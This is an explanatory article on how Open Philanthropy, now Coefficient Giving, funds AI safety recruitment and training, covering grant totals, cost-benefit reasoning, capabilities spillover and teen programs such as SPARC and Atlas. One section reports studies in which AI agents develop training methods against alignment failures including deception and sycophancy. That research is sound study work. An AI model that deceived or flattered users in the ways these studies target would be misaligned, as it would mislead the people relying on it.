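# Open Philanthropy's funding of recruitment, training and career changes in AI safety

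## Who paid to build the AI safety workforce, and how much

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that has paid for much of the recruitment and training of people who work on AI safety. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses "AI safety" for any work that reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI, whether technical research or policy. It estimates that a few dozen people did this work full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025.

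### The funder and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes and investigate grants, while Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, supplies most of the money. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (Stanford PACS) puts the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion.

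The new name reflects an attempt to bring in other donors. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change, it turned its programs into funds that outside philanthropists can join. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024. Chief executive Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that they supplied over $200 million in 2025, out of a record total of more than $1 billion.

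That billion covers every cause the organization supports, including global health, housing policy and farm animal welfare. It has funded AI safety since 2015. Berger recalls that the field was so small then that the money went mainly to talent pipelines and early-stage research centers. The spending felt highly speculative, and a shortage of people and strategic clarity held the work back.

### How the field grew

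Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people at a point between the two dates that 80,000 Hours gives, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Estimators tend to count staff at organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety, which misses university researchers who do similar work under another label and includes some employees whose jobs have little to do with catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours calculates growth of 3,000% over eight years, but that figure depends heavily on the starting number, which is given only as "a few dozen". It seems safe to say that the workforce grew more than tenfold.

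It is harder to say how much of the rise came from deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours attributes some of it to the surge of interest after large language models arrived, but thinks the field would have grown far less if nobody had tried to recruit for it. 80,000 Hours has a stake in that conclusion, since its business is recruitment and it has received funding from Open Philanthropy since 2017.

That effort is usually called field-building, which means work that increases the number, skill or connections of the people in a field. Open Philanthropy calls it capacity building. Field-builders write courses on AI risk, match students with mentors, plan conferences or run offices shared by several research groups. Direct work is the research, policy or engineering itself, though it can also build the field. A professor may spend most of her time on research and still train dozens of students. 80,000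 Hours also mentions SB-1047, a California bill on AI that was probably many policymakers' first exposure to the subject.

A talent pipeline is the series of programs a newcomer may go through before getting a job in the field. Open Philanthropy used the phrase as early as 2016 in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which explains its grant to a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. The nonprofit wanted to widen the pipeline for work on risks from advanced AI.

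Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes how Adam Kaufman moved into AI safety. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety club, and at a retreat he met the head of Redwood Research, a technical research lab. He then applied to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, spent it at Redwood, and took time off from his degree to stay there. Bergal, who makes grants on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, says she partly cherry-picked her cases, so they don't show how often careers go this way. Coefficient Giving supports university groups, MATS and Redwood, so a single funder can pay for the club, the fellowship and the job in a career like Kaufman's.

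### The capacity-building team

Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team makes most of the grants for recruitment and training. A global catastrophic risk could severely or even irreversibly harm people worldwide, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Open Philanthropy said the team aimed to increase the number of people trying to prevent such events and to help them achieve their goals, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. It wanted to find people who might one day become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees."

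The team used to be called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally. Many early AI safety workers came from this community. Bergal thinks that, among people now doing useful work, far more of those who arrived before 2023 came through effective altruism, while newcomers today more often discover AI safety directly.

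By March 2026 the team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity, and spent most of its effort on AI. Bergal reports that it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy put the team's running total, as of some point in 2025, at over $440 million across more than 1,270 grants. That total may include part of the $150 million, but giving about a third of the total in a single year is still a steep rise.

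The same figures imply an average grant of about $350,000. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers about the funder's call for AI capacity-building proposals, gives an average grant of around $300,000. Grants range from small ones for individuals to multi-year support for organizations.

Bergal lists the team's biggest grantees without giving sums:

- MATS.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups.
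- Constellation, a research center and shared workspace in Berkeley.
- BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.
- LISA, a shared workspace in London.
- Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI.
- 80,000 Hours.
- The events of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that holds workshops on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- A number of university groups.

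The team kept the same staff and work after the name change, but its grants now fall under two funds, one for AI and one for risks that cut across fields, so neither fund's total is the team's total. The cross-cutting fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, but it pays for academic research as well as field-building and career changes.

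### The wider totals

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives broader figures, which combine technical AI safety, security and field-building. The organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As late as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

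Coefficient Giving says it is in a hurry partly because its leaders think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. The other reason is that they expect many new donors, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use the new money well.

The largest grants Open Philanthropy names went to research organizations. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Resolution grant alone is about as large as the capacity-building team's total giving in 2025. Grants like these create jobs for trained people but don't pay for training, so the billion is not a recruitment budget.

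Subtraction may not give a reliable estimate of the recruitment budget. Coefficient Giving reports that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from $351 million leaves $194 million, which could be counted as field-building and security. Subtracting the team's $150 million as well would leave about $44 million for security alone.

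Neither calculation works, because the totals cover different things. The team's figure includes everything it funds, including projects on biosecurity and on several risks at once, while the $351 million excludes biosecurity. Coefficient Giving does not define "fieldbuilding" in the wider figure, so it may not match what the team funds. The timing may also differ, since a commitment made in one year can be paid out over three, and money "committed" may not be the same as money "given away."

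Outside estimates are even rougher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and funders in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. Its compiler found 226 grants in the two funds' public grant lists. Those lists are probably incomplete, because the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants that year.

No other funder came close to Coefficient Giving's total in 2025, whatever the exact sum. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, at $35 million; and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million. Together, the three gave less than a third of Coefficient Giving's estimated total. These figures cover all AI safety funding, including research.

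The gap may narrow a little. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder that made modest grants to individuals and new projects, is closing. A successor with full-time staff will replace it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

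### The programs by date

Open Philanthropy started with small sums, first paying for a summer program for teenagers with exceptional ability in mathematics. It then made its first grant to 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy (2017) described as one of a small number of grants to expand the effective altruism community. Four more general-support grants, dated between 2018 and 2022, brought the total for 80,000 Hours to about $11.1 million.

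Open Philanthropy also tried paying for doctorates. It chose its first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and awarded them an average of about $178,000 each over five years. The average for the eleven fellows in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* was about $167,000.

The summer program later received a final payment, which Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* calls an "exit grant". Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* lists the organizations that took over support for student groups.

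| Date | Program | Sum | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SPARC, a summer program for high-school students | $304,000 | Two years of support, through the Center for Applied Rationality | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | Center for Applied Rationality | $1,035,000 | Workshops on reasoning, and a pilot of SPARC in Europe | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | $1,125,000 | First grant, for new staff, higher salaries and marketing | Open Philanthropy |
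| 2018 | Open Phil AI Fellowship | about $1,245,000 | First class of seven doctoral researchers in machine learning | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 to 2022 | 80,000 Hours | about $10 million | Four further grants for general support | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | Forerunner of MATS | $250,000 | First grant, to a side project of Stanford students | Coefficient Giving |
| April 2022 | Open Phil AI Fellowship | about $1,840,000 | Class of eleven researchers | Good Ventures |
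| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 | Exit grant | Good Ventures |
| July 2025 | University group funding | none | Program closed; effective altruism groups sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism, AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit | Coefficient Giving |
| November 2025 | All programs | none | New name; programs became funds open to other donors | Coefficient Giving |

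## Deciding whether to fund people or research

A grantmaker with a million dollars for AI safety can pay researchers now, or it can find and train people who will do research and policy work later. The usual case for training people is the multiplier argument, which 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* explains with charitable giving. Someone who pledges a tenth of her income to effective charities does about twice as much good if she also persuades a friend to make the same pledge. Giving What We Can grew out of that idea and recruits people to make this pledge. By 2014 its members had given more than $6 to charity for every $1 the group had spent on building its membership.

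In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal applies the same reasoning to careers. A person can spend some time on direct work, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of her life. Bergal calls this the naive case. Its strength depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability.

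### When recruitment beats direct work

Both points fit into one condition. Recruitment is the better use of time if:

people reached × added chance that each enters the field × value of each career > value of the direct work given up

A course gets credit only for how much it raises a student's chance of entering the field. If it raises her chance from 30% to 35%, it gets credit for five percentage points, even if she later says it changed her life. The value of whatever she would have done instead also has to be subtracted from the value of her career. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should switch to AI. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk.

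Two invented examples show how the condition works. In the first, an organizer gives up a year of research to run a course for 50 students. The course raises each student's chance of entering the field by two percentage points, and each student who enters does 20 years of work as good as the organizer's. The expected gain is 50 × 0.02 × 20 = 20 years of work for the one year lost, so the course easily meets the condition.

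In the second example, a senior researcher gives up a year to run a workshop for 20 people. Nearly all of them were already heading into the field, so the workshop raises each person's chance of entering it by only one percentage point. Their careers also last 20 years, but a year of a typical participant's work is worth a tenth of a year of hers, so each career is worth two of her years. The expected gain is 20 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.4 of her years, which is less than the year she gives up. The workshop would have to raise each person's chance by more than 2.5 percentage points to produce a net gain.

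80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact as an example. BlueDot has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people through its courses, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but even if all seven staff had given up whole careers of equally good direct work, BlueDot would need credit for only slightly more than seven of the 1,000 careers to have the greater impact. 80,000 Hours admits that this calculation is simplified, since some alumni will leave the field and course facilitators outside the staff did part of the work.

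For a funder, the direct work given up is the research that the same money would have bought. The condition leaves out another cost to funders, the salaries that recruits will need for years afterwards. Those salaries leave less for other researchers if money is scarce, but if it is plentiful, the shortage is of good people to fund. One commenter on Bergal's post expected donors from Anthropic to make money plentiful very soon, and so favored starting training programs now.

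### How well the premises hold

Bergal thinks it is possible to influence career choices predictably, based on her team's surveys and many conversations with people in the field. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before he chose a year of AI safety internships. He lists a call with 80,000 Hours among the main influences on him. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS."

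Other people whom Bergal quotes describe a smaller effect. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, thinks that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved about six months, and says this led to a summer fellowship. If a program only brings someone in six months early, it gains half a year of work, and counting that as a 20-year career would overstate the benefit by a factor of 40.

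Recruits may also be less able than the people who recruit them. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with the best people far more productive than their peers. A program could recruit dozens of people and still produce less than its founder would have produced alone, or one exceptional recruit could justify its whole budget.

Critics also worry that fast growth will lower the field's quality. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replies in *AI safety undervalues founders* that research grants and later-stage programs can keep high standards even if early outreach attracts many weak candidates. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring. But reviewers have little time for each application, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so strict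 filters probably turn away some of the strong candidates that outreach attracts.

The premise about jobs looks weaker. In 2023, critics said that training programs were producing more aspiring researchers than the field could employ. MATS replied that its alumni had already started three teams or organizations that could hire others, and that it expected more funders to arrive. But Zurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026, which may be more than the field's full-time workforce in 2025.

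MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lack senior people who can supervise juniors, so they hire almost exclusively people who need little supervision. A recruit who never finds a supervisor may contribute very little, and one who takes a job from an equally good applicant adds nothing.

Some evidence suggests that many recruits do add something. 80,000 Hours says that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, and that some employers struggle to fill positions at all. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, although Zurek suspects that less prestigious fellowships do worse.

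The case for funding recruitment also depends on which jobs the recruits want. 80,000 Hours reports that the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. The case seems good for managers and operations staff, and much less certain for junior researchers.

### Whether safety researchers should become recruiters

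Bergal takes the multiplier argument further than most. She thinks many of the marginal hires at large safety organizations, those who would not have been hired on a slightly smaller budget, would do more good by founding a field-building organization or joining one early. Her examples of these employers include Redwood, Apollo, RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

She says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Her view comes partly from doing both kinds of grantmaking. From 2021 she split her time between technical research grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full time because she thought that team had several times more impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better than they did then.

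Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, for his reaction. Shlegeris said he didn't know how many of these people could found such an organization, but that any who could "should strongly consider doing so." He said MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and he thought it very unclear which was better. He considered MATS "at the very least competitive" and said anyone who had advised against working on it early on would have been wrong.

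His doubt about numbers matters because Bergal's claim is about "many" people. Someone can be a good junior researcher without the social and entrepreneurial skills that Bergal thinks field-building needs. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue field-building, but he put more emphasis on researchers doing it part-time. On that view, the choice is less stark than in the formula, because a researcher who mentors one day a week gives up only a fifth of her research time.

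These endorsements are weak evidence, because Bergal chose whom to ask and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. 80,000 Hours also agrees with her, and says that leaders throughout the field broadly do too, but it is a field-building organization.

Researchers have practical reasons not to move into field-building. 80,000 Hours says that technical jobs pay more at the median, that field-building looks less impressive on a CV outside AI safety, and that moving from direct work to field-building is easier than moving back. One commenter on Bergal's post proposed a form of insurance, in which Coefficient Giving would promise selected people $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected payments to be rare, since most of those people would find work within months.

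### Recruits who end up in capabilities work

Recruitment can do harm as well as good. Bergal mentions programs that misrepresent ideas about AI risk, alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make things worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, as a substantial harm. She still believes the benefits have outweighed the harms.

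Her readers argued at greater length about another risk, that people trained in AI safety may go on to make AI more powerful. One commenter on Bergal's post used made-up numbers to argue that a program can improve the balance between safety and capabilities work even if half its recruits go into capabilities. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought half was a very pessimistic guess for MATS. Another commenter, writing for MATS, said its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

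The 7 to 1 result is less reassuring than it looks, because judging a program by whether it improves the ratio implicitly assumes that a capabilities hire does only a tenth as much harm as a safety hire does good. By that standard, a program succeeds whenever it sends more than one person into safety for every ten it sends into capabilities. If the field started with 1,000 people in safety and 10,000 in capabilities, a program that sent 100 into safety and 900 into capabilities would leave totals of 1,100 and 10,900. That is slightly better than 10 to 1, but hardly anyone worried about AI would fund it.

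It is better to make that assumption explicit. Let S be the number of people a program adds to safety work, and C the number it adds to capabilities work. Let h be the harm done by one capabilities hire, measured in safety hires, so that if h is 2, it takes two safety hires to make up for one capabilities hire. The program's net effect is S − hC. It helps only if:

S / C > h

The program that sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities helps as long as one capabilities hire does less harm than eight safety hires do good. The program that sends 500 people into each field helps only if one capabilities hire does less harm than one safety hire does good.

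In 2023 MATS estimated that adding one of its typical scholars to safety research would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, which puts h between 0.1 and 0.2. It argued that safety had more easy problems left, and that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation." The commenter from MATS now favors an h of about 0.01. People who run a training program have an interest in a low number, but even if the 2023 estimate understated the harm tenfold, h would be between 1 and 2, still far below eight. An h below eight does not by itself justify a grant, because the net gain must also exceed the value of the research that the money could have bought.

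S and C should include only people whose careers the program changed. MATS said in 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since its typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. This makes C smaller. But MATS also said that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, so many of them would probably have done safety work without the program, which makes S smaller too.

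The effect on the ratio could be large. Suppose that of 90 alumni, 80 work in safety and ten in capabilities. If 60 of the 80 would have worked on safety regardless, and none of the other ten would have worked on AI at all, the true ratio is 20 to ten, or 2 to 1, instead of 8 to 1.

Another objection is that headcounts ignore which safety work helps. Some research makes today's models behave reliably but may not work on systems much smarter than people. A commenter on Bergal's post worried that this research could speed up capabilities without ever leading to a lasting solution, and wanted to count the people doing it on the capabilities side. If half of the safety hires fall into that group, a ratio of 8 to 1 becomes 4 to 5, and the program helps only if h is below 0.8. On MATS's estimate of h, it would still help. Someone who thinks this research greatly hastens dangerous systems would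 set h above 0.8 and conclude that the program does net harm.

In the same discussion, a commenter made the related objection that efforts to recruit people to work on extinction risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that capacity building has probably done strong net harm if those companies count among its effects. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought net harm was plausible but not obvious. He said that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must also count the benefit of having a community with a long public record of taking the problem seriously.

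Bergal was less persuaded by the objection. She thinks a world without the movement would have gained little time and would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expects any future speed-up to be much smaller, since AI now attracts huge amounts of money and interest from people with no concern about catastrophic risk. Both replies rest on guesses about a history that didn't happen. The dispute exposes a weakness in the break-even test, which treats all capabilities hires as alike, even though one recruit who founds a frontier lab could matter more than all the ordinary hires in the calculation.

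### Whether newcomers can catch up with AI

If AI systems will soon do the research, a person who starts training now may never have a useful career. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half of the people who began studying or working on AI safety in the following year would permanently lag behind the best AI systems at AI research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

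There is now good evidence that AI agents can do some alignment research better than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and that of a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

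In a later experiment covering more problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and started again. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

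The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

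The contest favored the agents, because they kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. But being able to try 150 methods cheaply is a real advantage, and most newcomers have less experience than these researchers had. A career of improving models against existing benchmarks is therefore probably a poor choice.

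The agents can also improve models much stronger than the small ones in the main experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

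All of these tasks came with a score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research where success is hard to judge, and that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new to have a test. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Wen and colleagues still describe alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers," because there are more exciting directions than people to pursue them.

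This evidence also weakens the case for some research grants. If an agent can do well-specified research for a few dollars an hour, paying a person to do it is poor value, whether or not that person is a new recruit. A funder could instead pay for agents and computing power. The people worth recruiting would be those who can choose problems and check results.

Those skills take time to learn. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. They expected demand for junior people who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. These were impressions from 23 interviews, and five years looks too long given what AI agents can already do.

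Bergal responds to the objection by saying that many people become useful quickly. She says that in many cases she has seen, including some university students, less than a year passed between someone getting involved and doing useful work. That weakens the objection, but if AI advances fast enough, a course may still gain little more time than its organizer gives up. Suppose that the 50 students in the hypothetical course become useful after one year and AI overtakes them a year later. Each career is then worth one year instead of 20, and the expected gain is 50 × 0.02 × 1 = 1 year, the same as the organizer gave up. With four useful years per career, the expected gain is four times that.

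The objection is also weaker outside research. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks and what might reduce them. The person who raised the objection agreed that it applied much less to policy and communications. Bergal conceded that short timelines count somewhat against programs for much younger people, such as high-school students, though one commenter claimed in reply that some of them had done useful work within a year.

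## Looking for talent among high-school students

Several of Open Philanthropy's early recruitment grants paid for summer programs for teenagers. A 17-year-old usually hasn't chosen a degree or a career, so a program that interests her in AI risk could influence both choices. By contrast, a graduate student who first hears about AI risk at 25 has already spent years on another subject.

The drawback for the funder is the wait, since a student who attends a camp at 17 may not finish her first degree for another five years. It is also hard to tell at that age who will become an outstanding researcher or official. And minors need more protection than adults, including from adults who want to recruit them to a cause.

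### SPARC and ESPR

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free two-week camp in the United States for mathematically gifted high-school students. When Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2016, it was three years old and relied mostly on volunteers. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science, managed the program, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI, raised money from companies. Both have since become well-known AI safety researchers. The camp's 2015 budget was about $90,000.

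SPARC taught applied reasoning, but its funders also wanted students to learn about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave about $30,000 a year for a plan that included many classes on AI, two of them on AI's effects on society. The plan also covered career choice, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration." Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) that it hoped students would become more aware of effective altruism and of risks from advanced AI.

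The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) grew out of an eight-day pilot that Open Philanthropy funded with $120,000. By 2017 it was a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR* (2017). It later became independent of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Open Philanthropy gave it $510,000 over two years. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $4,715,000 also covered a London residency for alumni.

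Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not easily judge SPARC's impact, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its high opinion of the instructors and on the students' obvious talent. That was reasonable for a first grant, but its plans for follow-up were odd. The five questions it planned to ask later were mostly about a new logistics manager and the camp's fundraising, and none were about what the students went on to do.

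### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas was a much more expensive attempt to find the same kind of student. Sydney Von Arx, Jonas Vollmer and Ashley Lin announced it on LessWrong on April 3, 2022, in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, with applications due a week later. The fellowship offered about 100 students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer program. Students in high school or aged 14 to 19 could apply. The founders complained that much of the world's talent was stuck in high school, "rowing to get into Harvard," when it could be working on things that mattered.

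They also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student who then got in. A commenter on the announcement worried that this would encourage glowing references for weak candidates. The reply was that nominations only spread the word and played no part in admissions.

Open Philanthropy gave the Atlas Fellowship $5 million in March 2022, through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave another $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. FTX collapsed that November, and it is unclear how much of the Future Fund's money Atlas kept. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022 and, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023), a final $2 million the following April, bringing its total to $8.8 million.

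In its first summer, Atlas ran five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one in England. It counted 111 participants, although Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of the organization's tax filings, gives 106.

Applicants for Atlas's second year spent up to an hour on a preliminary form, then two to five hours on written questions, and those who did well had video interviews. Atlas looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind. It suggested an SAT score of 1500 or an olympiad medal as signs of ability, but told students without such credentials to try the problems anyway.

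In one problem, Aisha was analyzing Brett's genes, Brett was analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen was analyzing Darius's. Brett had gene A, Aisha and Darius didn't, and nobody knew whether Carmen did. The question was whether anyone with the gene was analyzing someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen lacks the gene, Brett is analyzing someone without it, and if she has it, she is analyzing Darius, who doesn't. Other questions were more open-ended, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music.

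The core classes covered reasoning under uncertainty, markets, mathematical modeling, initiative and integrity. Electives included risk from artificial general intelligence, machine learning, climate change and ending poverty. The organizers were open about their interest in AI risk and about the influence of effective altruism, and promised a special focus on AI in 2023.

The scholarship fell to $10,000 in the second year, according to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023). The organizers did not explain the cut in the announcement. Finalists who just missed a place received $1,000, as they had in 2022.

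Atlas closed after its second summer. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Vollmer wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but that funders were now unlikely to support such growth. The program had also achieved less than he hoped. He and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves because AI was advancing so fast.

### What each student cost

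The best figures are for 2023, when Atlas spent $4,456,125 and hosted 88 students, according to Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, another summary of the fellowship's tax filings. That is about $50,600 per student, or about $46,500 after subtracting the roughly $364,000 Atlas earned in rent.

Scholarships and other payments to individuals made up less than a quarter of the spending. Without them, the program would still have cost about $39,000 per student before rent, partly because Atlas spent $1.1 million on premises. Public criticism focused on the scholarships, but the program's other costs were the larger problem in 2023.

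The cost of the Atlas Fellowship in 2022 is uncertain. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* gives expenses of $3.5 million and Lucidodata's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* gives $8.1 million, although both rely on tax filings. For 106 students, that is either $33,000 or $76,000 each. The difference between the totals is close to the value of 100 scholarships of $50,000, so the lower figure may leave out awards that Atlas had promised but not yet paid.

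ESPR looks far cheaper than Atlas. Its 2017 grant of $340,000 over two years comes to $4,250 per student, if the grant covered all its costs and about 40 students came each summer. Suppose that one student in 20 goes into AI safety because of the program. Each extra person would then cost $85,000 through ESPR and about $1 million through Atlas, at Atlas's 2023 cost per student. Atlas could still have been better value if its students were much more talented or more likely to change course, but it would have needed roughly twelve times the effect per student to match ESPR.

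### Whether teenagers should get $50,000

The most detailed criticism of the scholarships came from a SPARC alum whom Atlas had rejected. In *Atlas Fellowship*, a post on the EA Forum, the alum asked why Atlas needed $50,000 awards when SPARC and ESPR already attracted excellent students, and guessed that $5,000 with no conditions would draw just as many good applicants. The alum had also heard that many fellows came from families who could already pay for college.

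Two fellows replied that the money gave them freedom that a college scholarship would not. One had considered a gap year working abroad, possibly unpaid, and knew that well-off parents wouldn't pay for it. The other cited a poll Vollmer had run among the fellows. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, seven said their parents were paying for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic objected that fellows had good reason to say a scholarship would help if they thought they might get more money.

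Other commenters defended the size of the award. They argued that if the best students achieve vastly more than very good ones, a large premium to attract one could be worth paying, and that students from rich families might not notice a small award. Skeptics answered that a promising young person with a good project could already get a grant from effective altruist funders, and that easy money might attract the wrong people.

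The argument that the money gave fellows freedom would be stronger if more of them had used it. One fellow reported, less than a year after the awards, that many had not touched theirs. At the end of 2023 Atlas still owed $3.1 million in grants, and it paid out $688,000 to earlier winners the next year. Some were presumably saving for college, but the unspent money suggests that most were not waiting for cash to start an urgent project. The award was also meant to attract applicants, yet Atlas still found 99 fellows after cutting it by four fifths. It is unknown whether they were as good as the first group.

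### Recruiting minors to a cause

When a program flies a 17-year-old to California and houses, feeds and pays her, she is not in a strong position to reject what its staff believe. She may also look up to them and have no friends nearby who disagree with them. This would be a concern even if the staff were right about AI.

The Atlas organizers said they did not select students for their values or design the program to change career plans. They wanted instructors who would help students clarify their own values. Open Philanthropy, however, described the fellowship as helping students "pursue highly impactful careers," and classed its first grant as part of its work to grow the community reducing global catastrophic risks. A camp can teach honestly while its funder hopes for recruits, but organizers who need another grant have a reason to care how many alumni go on to work on those risks.

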